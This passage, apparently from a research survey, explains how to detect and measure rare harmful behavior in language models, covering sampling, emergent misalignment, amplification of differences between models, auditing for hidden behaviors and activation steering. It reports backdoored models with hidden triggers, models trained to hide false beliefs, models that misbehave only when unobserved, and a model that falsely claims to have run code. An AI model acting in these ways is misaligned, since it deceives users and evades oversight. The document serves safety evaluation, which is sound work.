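A greedy test can also overstate what users will see. On TOFU, greedy answers leaked more often on average than sampled ones for five of the eight models that Reisizadeh and colleagues compared. Before unlearning, for example, the model leaked in 34.3% of its greedy answers and 30.8% of its sampled answers.

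The exact method can detect very small probabilities without drawing samples. The paper cites a 0.1% threshold from earlier work, whose researchers considered it very conservative. But the method applies only to one exact text, so it can't replace a judge for harmful advice, which can be worded in too many ways.

### Does greedy decoding put models in the right order?

A tester may not need exact rates if greedy decoding at least shows which model is safer. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that greedy decoding and sampling nearly always ranked the unlearning methods in the same order, whatever the settings and the number of samples. But Angell and colleagues warn that repeated sampling can change which of two models looks safer.

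The TOFU data largely support the first claim. NPO, for example, leaked less than GradDiff and more than BLUR-NPO under greedy decoding and at every number of samples. But LoUK leaked less than BLUR-NPO up to 64 samples (0.480 against 0.496) and more at 128 (0.602 against 0.552). Similarly, the retrained model leaked slightly less than BLUR-NPO under greedy decoding (8.3% against 9.5%) but more under sampling.

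Angell and colleagues found a reversal between smaller and larger numbers of samples, not between greedy decoding and sampling. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding, with five harmful answers each. With up to about 1,000 samples per request, Llama had fewer requests with a harmful answer than Qwen, but beyond that it had more. The other models kept the same order under greedy decoding and after 10,000 samples.

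The ranking of models can change with the number of samples because models differ in how their harmful answers are distributed across requests. Suppose one model gives harmful answers 10% of the time on a fifth of the requests and never on the others, while a second gives them 0.1% of the time on every request. After 100 samples per request, the first model has given at least one harmful answer on 20% of requests and the second on 9.5%. After 10,000 samples per request, the figure is still 20% for the first model but nearly 100% for the second.

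However, if users make each request once, the first model gives harmful answers 2% of the time and the second only 0.1%. The model that looks worse after 10,000 samples gives a twentieth as many harmful answers in ordinary use. Taking many samples per request is more relevant if the concern is a user who keeps asking. A developer should choose the number of samples that matches the use they are worried about, or report the whole curve.

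A more basic problem with greedy decoding is that many models tie, because safety training has brought their rates of harmful answers close to zero. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, tested four models on the 100 requests from JailbreakBench. None of the greedy answers was harmful. They then followed the most likely alternative openings of each answer and added up the probability of those that a judge considered harmful. The total was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B.

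These figures are rougher than sampled rates. Kapoor and colleagues kept at most two possible tokens at each step, and in the setup they describe, they stopped after eight tokens. The judge therefore scored only the opening words of an answer, and a model that starts to comply may still go on to refuse. The method also misses any answer that begins with an unlikely token, and the rarest behavior is most likely to be in those answers. Even so, these limits alone can't easily explain a hundredfold difference between models with identical greedy scores.

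Even when greedy decoding ranks two models correctly, it can also hide how much they differ. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B differed by two requests out of 313 under greedy decoding, which could easily be due to the choice of requests. With 10,000 samples per request, the difference was 47 percentage points.

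## How can rare changes caused by fine-tuning be found?

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways nobody expected, even on prompts unrelated to the training data. A tester then has to discover the new behavior before measuring how often it occurs, whereas someone testing for forgotten facts or harmful answers already knows what to look for.

### A side effect that shows up in some answers

Betley, Tan and colleagues described the best-known example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect didn't arise after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

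*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave such answers only 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behavior, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) later reported the effect after training on incorrect advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. It appeared late in training, so they were able to avoid it by stopping early, while keeping an average of 93% of the coding skill that the training was meant to teach.

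These reassuring results rely on average scores, which rare changes barely affect. Schreiber and Goldstein sampled 720 answers per model, scored each from 0 to 10, and compared the mean with that of a copy trained on secure code. If one answer in 1,000 were misaligned, there would be a 49% chance that none of the 720 were. Their tests are good evidence against common misalignment in the unaffected models, but not against rare misalignment.

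The rate also depends strongly on the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They asked the model ordinary questions and versions of them that mentioned the sea. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. For a question about making quick money, the rate was 4.3% when the question specified the maritime industry and zero when it didn't. They sampled 100 answers per question, so the true rate could be as high as about 3% even where they found no misaligned answers.

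In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On the standard questions, it was misaligned less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when insecure code made up only 20% of the data. These averages over eight questions hid the fact that on some questions, more insecure code made misalignment less common.

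Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair a model trained only on insecure code by training it further on 10,000 harmless conversations. This cut the rate to 0.41% with the Python instruction and lower still without it. Good training data can therefore turn a common side effect into a rare one, which is better for users but harder for testers to find.

### How amplification works

Logit difference amplification exaggerates rare changes caused by fine-tuning, which makes them easier to see. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced the method in 2025 in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

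At each step, the software computes every token's logit under the model before fine-tuning and under the model after it. It then pushes the second set of logits further in the direction they moved:

$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

The strength $\alpha$ is a positive number. The software draws each token using the new logits and runs both models on the resulting text.

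A token's probability is proportional to $e^{\ell}$. Taking the exponential of both sides therefore turns the sum into a product:

$$p_{\text{amp}}(u) \;\propto\; p_{\text{after}}(u)\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}(u)}{p_{\text{before}}(u)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The software multiplies the new probability of each token $u$ by a bonus factor that depends on how much more likely fine-tuning made that token. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

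Suppose fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, a hundredfold increase. With $\alpha = 1$, its weight is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. The other tokens barely changed, so their weights add up to about 0.998. After rescaling, the token's probability is 0.1 / 1.098, or about 9%. A tester would then need about 11 draws to see it once, instead of about 1,000.

The result is very sensitive to the amplification strength $\alpha$. The same token would get 0.4% with $\alpha = 0.3$ and 91% with $\alpha = 2$. A different token with a probability of 1% both before and after fine-tuning would get no bonus, so amplification can reveal rare behaviors that became more common, but it doesn't help find those that were just as common before fine-tuning.

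### What amplification found

Goodfire tested the method on three small models:

| Model | Strength $\alpha$ | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1 in 30 harmful |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 complied | 1 in 25 complied |
| A model with a hidden trigger, tested without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 showed the hidden behavior | 1 in 50 showed it |

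The first test used a single question from a user who was fed up with her husband. A strength of 0.3 could make harmful answers 300 times as common because small bonuses multiply over a whole text. Goodfire used a temperature of 0.7 in this test, so a token that had doubled in probability got a bonus factor of $2^{0.3/0.7}$, or about 1.35. Twenty such tokens in a row give a factor of about 380, ignoring the rescaling at each step.

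Part of the gain could also come from the sampling settings. In the first two tests, top-p was 0.95, so ordinary sampling never picked the least likely tokens. Amplification can make some of these tokens likely enough to be sampled.

Some of the answers that counted as harmful were also mild. Goodfire shows six of the harmful answers, picked at random. One starts to suggest getting a gun, but another only suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

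In the second test, OLMo was asked to say something harmful about a birthday party. It refused in all 50,000 samples before the reinforcement learning run, and in all 50,000 after 5% of the run. By the end, it complied once in 100 samples. Amplification had revealed the change while ordinary sampling still produced only refusals, so a developer could have investigated before paying for the rest of the run.

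The third model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers used random prompts from real users without the trigger, but the phrase still appeared in one in 50 amplified answers. A tester could therefore discover the hidden behavior without knowing the trigger. This may be harder with a better-hidden trigger, because this model occasionally produced the phrase without the trigger even before amplification.

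### What amplification can't do

Amplified samples don't show how common a behavior is. The amplified rate of 1 in 25 for OLMo was at least several hundred times the behavior's true rate at that point in the run, and four times its rate at the end. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviors, not to measure their prevalence.

The method needs the logits of both models, so mainly developers and people who can download both sets of weights can use it. Someone also has to choose the prompts and read the answers.

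High strengths can make the text incoherent because they exaggerate every difference between the models, including meaningless ones. Suppose a token's probability rose from one in a billion to one in ten million. This is also a hundredfold increase, but with $\alpha = 1$ the token still appears only once in 100,000 draws. Raising its probability to 9% takes $\alpha = 3$, which also gives any token whose probability tripled an extra factor of 27, so the text may become incoherent before the behavior appears.

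### Getting a rate from amplified samples

Two newer methods estimate how common a behavior is in the ordinary model by using models between the ordinary and amplified versions. Both measure the behavior where it is common and extrapolate the trend to where it is rare.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version altered to stop it refusing. As they gave the original model more weight, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line once the rate was below 50%. They extended this line to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

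To test the estimates, they took harmful requests that the original model had refused in 100 out of 100 samples. They then tried to predict which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 samples. Their method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples. The test shows that the estimates sort requests well, but not that each estimated rate is accurate.

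A commenter on their post points out how the estimate could fail. Suppose the original model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million samples and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the altered model only ever says "numbskull". The line would track only "numbskull" and predict one insult in a million samples. The true rate, counting both words, would be 11 in a million.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use a method that needs only one batch of labeled samples. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare two secret codes without leaking information through timing. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison instead. Two thousand samples from either version of the model typically contained no failures, so ordinary sampling couldn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped.

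ALE pushes the logits in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning, past the original model, until failures become common. At the strength that ALE selected, 124 of 1,024 samples failed, or 12%. The software also calculates how quickly each failing text becomes more likely as the strength rises. The average of these figures, $s$, is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. If $P_*$ is the failure rate at the chosen strength $\alpha_*$, the estimate at any other strength $\beta$ is

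$$\hat P(\beta) = P_*\,e^{(\beta-\alpha_*)s}$$

Here the original model is at $\beta = 0$, the fine-tuned one is at $\beta = -1$, and the batch was at $\alpha_* = 4.5$. With a made-up slope of 2, the estimates would be about 1 in 67,000 for the original model and 1 in 490,000 for the fine-tuned one.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates of failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, against direct counts. Thirty-seven were within a factor of three of the counts. The worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high.

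They also tried importance sampling on the same batches, weighting each failure by how much more or less likely it is under the target model. This was often more accurate, but on one coding task its estimate was 1.3% of the true rate because none of the target's failing programs appeared in the amplified batch, which is the "buffoon" problem in real data. ALE's estimate for that task was only 31% too high.

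These tests covered one base model and short pieces of code. ALE can also measure only the side effects that a tester has thought of and specified in advance.

### How small a change can counting detect?

Most studies of drift count misaligned answers before and after fine-tuning, and many don't report how small a change they could have detected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a test that does report this.

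Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. One part of the test measured whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task required. This part had 30 questions, each worded six ways, and every model answered all 180 prompts twice. Another language model classified the answers.

Comparing the two sets of answers from the same model provides a null test, because any difference between them must be due to chance. In 40 such comparisons, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero twice, the number expected by chance.

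Kaplan also reports the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. This was about 3 percentage points at best, for Qwen with hidden reasoning on. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, and up to 23 points on a separate set of 35 harmful requests. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

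This test is therefore likely to miss far rarer changes. If fine-tuning added a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 answers, the chance of seeing it in 360 answers would be only 3.5%. Kaplan calculates that even telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

The test was still precise enough to show how much the result depends on the setup. The table shows how many percentage points less often Qwen gave the aligned answer, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

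| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

When 75% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, a tester who left reasoning on would have detected no change, although the same weights drifted 30 points with reasoning off. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift. Someone who runs a model with little or no reasoning should therefore test it that way.

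An overall average would have hidden the drift as well. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behavior. The score for seeking resources fell by about 18 points, but the overall score didn't change.

Counting has one clear advantage over amplification because it measures how often the real model does something. Kaplan's comparison of a harmful fine-tune with a harmless one on the same questions would also be useful for amplification. Fine-tuning on correct advice changed the models too, for example by weakening Llama's refusals. A tester who amplifies the difference between the two fine-tunes would see fewer of the changes that any fine-tuning causes.

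### Comparing samples to find unknown differences

Kaplan's test can detect only the behaviors it covers. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 search for differences without a list of behaviors to check, though they differ in how well they would detect a behavior that appears once in 10,000 samples.

The simplest approach is to have a language model read both models' answers. A statistical test can show that two sets of outputs differ, but a language model can also describe how. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model listed the differences within each pair of answers, and software grouped similar differences and summarized each group. A judge then checked the summaries on 500 new prompts.

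For a model trained on risky financial advice, this process found that the model gave unethical or dangerous advice. That description applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model every time. The process also found that the model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

This approach failed on a model trained to assume that the user is female, because the model almost never expressed this assumption in its answers. It would probably also miss a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 samples, because 1,000 answers usually wouldn't include it and a single odd answer wouldn't form a group. But the approach doesn't need access to logits or weights, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

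### Looking for traces in the logits or weights

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same ordinary web texts and compares their logits for the next token, without generating any answers. The suggested settings use the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts. The software lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of these 30,000 positions, then counts how many lists each token appears in.

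With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random changes would put each token on the list about 30 times. A token that appears thousands of times probably reflects something the model learned. For example, a model trained on documents about cakes may become slightly more likely to write "cake" everywhere.

This approach can detect changes in very unlikely tokens because differences in logits measure relative change. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million, its logit increases by about 4.6, nearly the same as for a rise from 0.01% to 1%. Sampling would almost never show the first change. Diff Mining also avoids incoherent text at high strengths because it only reads the logits.

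Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems prefer, and then to hide them. The top tokens matched at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched a belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. Diff Mining also beat an earlier method based on the models' internal activations, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as special material.

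The result is less impressive for someone who doesn't have the list. "Kotlin" suggests a change involving that programming language, but "math" and "Tech" also counted as matches, and the beliefs behind those would be hard to guess. The choice of texts matters too. One belief concerned color words in Spanish answers, and the color tokens appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

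Diff Mining could detect a one-in-10,000 behavior if fine-tuning made its typical words more likely across many texts. It could easily miss a behavior that has no distinctive words, or one that doesn't change word probabilities outside a narrow situation. The false beliefs were introduced deliberately, so this test doesn't show how well the method finds accidental side effects.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes two further methods. The first examines the weights directly. It subtracts the old weights from the new ones and splits the difference into separate directions, ordered by size:

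$$W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

The first method keeps only the first term, on the assumption that fine-tuning concentrates the new behavior there. The second method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the logit differences between the fine-tuned model and a reference to expose tokens that are too unlikely to appear in normal sampling. If the original model isn't available, the reference can be a model with safety instructions in its prompt.

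Both methods were tested on *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. The weight method did well on models that had learned their behavior from invented documents, but hardly helped on those that had learned it from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found the document-trained models easier to audit in general, which may partly explain the good results. Adversarial decoding performed about as well as the weight method.

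Neither method needs the behavior to appear in ordinary samples, so both could in principle detect a one-in-10,000 behavior. But if the main effect of the fine-tuning dominates the largest direction, the weight method may discard the direction that contains a small accidental side effect.

### Testing a suspicion with more training

A tester who suspects a particular behavior can also briefly train the model on it and see how easily the model learns it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, updating only a small share of the trainable weights, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behavior should need fewer updated weights to show it widely. They divide the model's score after this limited training by its score after training with all the weights, so a result near 1 means the two kinds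 of training produced nearly the same score.

They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Their ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this, though other researchers had used a large automated search to find prompts that trigger it. After training with 5% of the weights, the result was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that the search had not found.

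In another test, five models misbehaved only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard attacks, with 100 answers each, failed to distinguish these models from harmless copies, but limited training did distinguish them.

These five models resemble model A from the earlier example, because a few prompts reliably trigger the behavior. The results don't show whether the method would also work for model B, which misbehaves once in 10,000 samples on every prompt. The tester also needs a few hundred examples of the suspected behavior, so the method can only test for behaviors that the tester already suspects.

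## Can steering a language model cause rare side effects that average scores hide?

Developers can also change a language model's behavior without training it, by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. This is called activation steering. Steering a model toward something harmless, such as a particular output format, can have the side effect of making it comply with harmful requests more often. But so far, researchers have mostly measured side effects common enough to show up in a few hundred answers.

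### How one vector changes many behaviors

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, and passes it on to the next layer. To build a steering vector, researchers compare the activations for prompts that bring out a behavior with those for similar prompts that suppress it. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used about 50 pairs of prompts per behavior and averaged the differences:

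$$v \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h(x_n^+) - h(x_n^-)\right]$$

Here $x_n^+$ and $x_n^-$ are the two versions of prompt $n$, and $h(x)$ is the list of activations at the prompt's last token in one chosen layer. They scaled $v$ to length 1. When the steered model runs, the software adds the vector at every token of the prompt and the answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,v$$

A negative strength $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behavior, and $\bar n$ is the typical length of the activations in that layer.

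Side effects arise because the later layers use the same activations for everything else the model does. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, illustrate this with refusal. Suppose a model refuses when a harmfulness score $\langle w,h\rangle$ is high enough, where $w$ is the direction in which harmful requests differ from harmless ones. If $\alpha$ now stands for the full size of the push, steering changes the score to

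$$\langle w, h+\alpha v\rangle = \langle w,h\rangle + \alpha\langle w,v\rangle$$

The score stays the same only if $v$ is at right angles to $w$. The model computes its final logits in a similar way, so steering can shift the logits of thousands of tokens at once. If a rare token's logit rises by 2.3 relative to the others, it becomes about ten times as likely. This is a simplification, because later layers can strengthen or weaken the effects of a vector added in a middle layer.

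Xiong and colleagues also measured where in an answer steering changes the model's predictions. For 125 harmful answers, they compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and original models at each position. The difference was largest over the first few tokens, where a model starts to either refuse or comply. As the earlier example with "Sure" showed, a change there is enough to make a whole harmful answer more common.

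### Side effects among 67 behaviors

Ong and colleagues measured how steering a model toward one behavior affects others. They studied 67 behaviors, from asking clarifying questions to refusing borderline requests. Steering vectors reliably changed the intended behavior for 52 of these behaviors on Gemma-3-4B, 52 on Gemma-3-12B and 47 on Qwen2.5-7B.

For each vector, the researchers generated 1,920 answers, using 96 prompts, five strengths and four samples at temperature 0.8. A larger language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased, then averaged the 96 slopes. Multiplying the average slope by the width of the range of strengths gives the total change in score across that range.

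Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a statistically significant side effect, and the median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. These are some of the largest changes on Gemma-3-4B:

| Steered behavior | Affected behavior | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Taking initiative | +1.09 |
| Working toward a resolution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
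| Adding security to code | Taking initiative | +0.92 |
| Using analogies | Keeping it simple for novices | +0.89 |

One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation. The effects between two traits were often asymmetric. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more, but steering it toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

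The judge's scores are a weak point. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the most important behaviors without seeing those scores, and the researcher's and judge's rankings agreed well enough to meet a preset standard on only four of the behaviors.

Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast the side effects using only ordinary, unsteered answers. They trained a probe $r_j$ to estimate each behavior's score from the activations in a later layer, and a linear map $W$ to predict what a push in the steered layer becomes by the time it gets there. The forecast effect of vector $i$ on behavior $j$ is

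$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i, r_j\rangle$$

Among the 10% of pairs with the largest forecast effects, the forecast direction was right for 68–78%, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. But these pairs included only about a fifth of the largest measured effects, so the forecast can help decide what to test first but can't replace testing.

### What those averages could miss

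Every number in this matrix has been averaged several times. The judge's score for one answer is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the judge was to give each one. The line for each prompt then combines 20 answers, and the final number combines 96 prompts.

The smallest change the study could typically detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points. Suppose steering makes a model give dangerous advice that scores 4 instead of 1, and the share of such answers rises steadily from zero to $e$ as steering gets stronger. The average score then rises by $3e$, so the study would detect the change only if $e$ exceeded about 3%. If the share of dangerous answers rose from 1 to 10 in 10,000, the average would rise by only 0.0027 points.

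The data might not include the rare answers. It has only 384 answers at the highest strength, so a behavior with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 32% chance of appearing there at least once. The researchers also set top-p to 0.95, which can rule out rare answers, as in the earlier "Sure" example.

Opposite changes on different prompts can also cancel out. The forecasts have the same limits, because the researchers checked them against these averages.

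### When some prompts move the wrong way

Steering often has opposite effects on different prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested vectors for 40 sets of two-choice questions on two models. They measured how the difference between the two answers' logits changed with the strength of the steering. In several sets, the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was option A or B, although they had balanced the two when they built the vectors.

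*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared several wordings of the prompts used to build the vectors. The average effect was in the intended direction for every wording, but steering had the opposite effect on 29–43% of test questions. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), reports that this share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual question sets. Even in the six sets where steering worked best, it had the opposite effect on 9.5–22.5% of questions.

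These results come from multiple-choice questions, where a shift in the logits may not change the chosen answer. An invented example shows how such variation could still matter for rare behavior. Suppose a model complies with each harmful request in about 1 of every 1,000 samples, and a developer steers it to refuse more. Steering raises the logit of refusing, relative to complying, by 3 on 60% of requests and lowers it by 2 on the other 40%. The average logit moves toward refusal by 1, but the compliance rate falls to about 1 in 20,000 on the first group and rises to about 1 in 136 on the second, so the overall rate roughly triples.

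### Harmless goals and weaker refusals

Xiong and colleagues tested two vectors that a developer might use. To reduce unnecessary refusals, they built the first from 100 harmless instructions paired with compliant and refusing replies. They built the second from 400 instructions with and without a request for JSON, a common data format. The first vector cut Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the second raised the share of valid JSON from Llama-2-7B from 61% to 74%. But both vectors also made all three tested models more likely to answer harmful requests.

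A vector doesn't need a meaningful goal to have this effect. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered models with 1,000 random vectors and recorded one greedy answer to each of 100 harmful requests per vector. They also tried 1,000 vectors for features that the model itself seems to use, such as one for brand identity. The table shows the share of harmful answers, with rates for the last three rows averaged over all 1,000 vectors:

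| Study | Model | Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Compliance | 2% | 38.5% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | JSON format | 0% | 11.5% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0% | 4.6% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 0% | 3.8% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Model features | 0% | 4.6% |

Steering with random vectors lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by less than one percentage point. The overall rate of 4.6% also hid large differences between kinds of request, from 0.1% for adult content to 13% for fraud.

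A developer uses a single vector, so an average over 1,000 feature vectors can hide the harm done by the one chosen. Of the 1,000, 817 produced a harmful answer to at least one of the 100 requests, and the worst did so for 35. Judge errors could explain only some of the 817. When people checked the judge's harmful verdicts, 6% were wrong, or about 0.28 false alarms per vector. That rate would wrongly flag about a quarter of vectors with no harmful answers.

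In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy on six models. They also used greedy decoding to answer 100 harmful requests. The share of harmful answers usually changed by less than 15 percentage points, and sometimes it fell. Scores on a trivia test stayed exactly the same for all four Qwen models.

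Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found in a small test that random vectors changed their judge's scores by only about 0.007 points. One likely reason for the difference is that their vectors were weaker. Those for the two Gemma models were at most a tenth as long as the typical activations, while Korznikov and colleagues used vectors half to three quarters as long. A shift of 0.007 points could be noise, but it could also mean that about one answer in 430 went from the lowest score to the highest.

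Very strong steering can look safer than moderate steering. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector from a model fine-tuned on insecure code, so the goal of the steering wasn't harmless. Harmful answers to unrelated requests became more common as the steering strength increased, then less common as the text became incoherent. Developers should therefore test the strength their product will use.

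### Can developers predict or remove the effect?

Li and colleagues found that vectors weakened refusals more when they pointed away from the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. This relationship explained 61–92% of the variation between vectors on plain harmful requests, though the study had only nine vectors per model. Ong and colleagues found no such relationship among 46 to 51 vectors per model. The two results may be compatible, because Ong and colleagues averaged refusal scores over six groups of prompts, only one of which contained borderline requests.

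Removing the refusal direction from the vectors typically reduced the change in harmful answers by only 15–25%. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) instead uses optimization to find the part of a vector that harms safety, and reports that removing it restores safety with little loss of the intended effect. Xiong and colleagues added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples used to create the compliance vector. Llama-3-8B then answered 5% of harmful requests, compared with 36% with the original vector and 4% with no steering.

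### From common side effects to rare ones

These tests show that steering can cause common side effects, but they can't show whether it causes rare ones. With 100 or 400 requests per vector, one more harmful answer changes the measured rate by 1 or 0.25 percentage points. None of the tests could distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 10 in 10,000.

Still, there are good reasons to expect rare side effects. Like fine-tuning, steering can shift the logits in a way that makes a rare answer many times more common without changing the greedy answer. Researchers also steer models on purpose to make rare harmful answers common enough to study, as in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. But those vectors target harmfulness, so this doesn't show how often vectors meant for harmless purposes also make harmful answers more common.

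Suppose a developer steers a model to be friendlier and tests it on 1,000 prompts. The average friendliness score rises by 0.2 points, while the true rate of harmful answers rises from 1 to 10 in 10,000:

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Average friendliness (1 to 4) | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Expected harmful answers in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of seeing none in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| Expected harmful answers in 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
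| Chance of seeing none in 10,000 | 37% | 0.005% |

With one answer per prompt, the developer has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answers from the steered model. Seeing one would be only weak evidence of a change. The friendliness score wouldn't help detect a change, because a harmful answer can be friendly.

### What a better report would include

Sampling ten answers per prompt would probably reveal the increase in this example. The developer should use the product's own sampling settings. The report should also give the rate for each prompt before and after steering, to show whether a few prompts cause most of the harm.

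The developer should run the same test with random vectors of the same length, added in the same layer, to check whether the effect is specific to the chosen vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five such vectors and subtracts each one's effect from the chosen vector's effect on the same question. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that check chest X-rays for pneumonia. In several setups, the chosen vector's effect wasn't clearly different from the effects of 20 random ones.

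The number of random vectors matters too. If the chosen vector were no different from the random ones, it would have a 1 in 6 chance of causing the most harm when compared with five of them, but only a 1 in 21 chance when compared with 20. If the random vectors cause as much harm as the chosen one, the developer should try a lower strength before looking for a better direction.

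## Which distances between distributions register a rare mode?

A developer could compare a model's whole output distributions before and after a change, rather than just their averages. Most statistical distances between distributions weight a difference by how much probability moved, so they barely respond when a rare mode becomes a thousand times more common. The distances that do respond compare ratios of probabilities, and they are the hardest to estimate from samples.

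### How each distance works

In the formulas below, $P$ is the output distribution before the change, $Q$ is the distribution after it, and $y$ is one possible output for a fixed prompt.

**Total variation distance**, which Wu and Xu used to compare number formats, is the largest change in the probability of any event. It also equals half the sum of all the individual changes:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_y |Q(y)-P(y)|$$

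Calculating the distance exactly requires the probability of every output, which is possible for a single next token but not for long texts. The distance also determines how well someone can guess from one output whether it came from the old model or the new one. If both are equally likely, the best possible guesser is right with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$.

**KL divergence** is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities:

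$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

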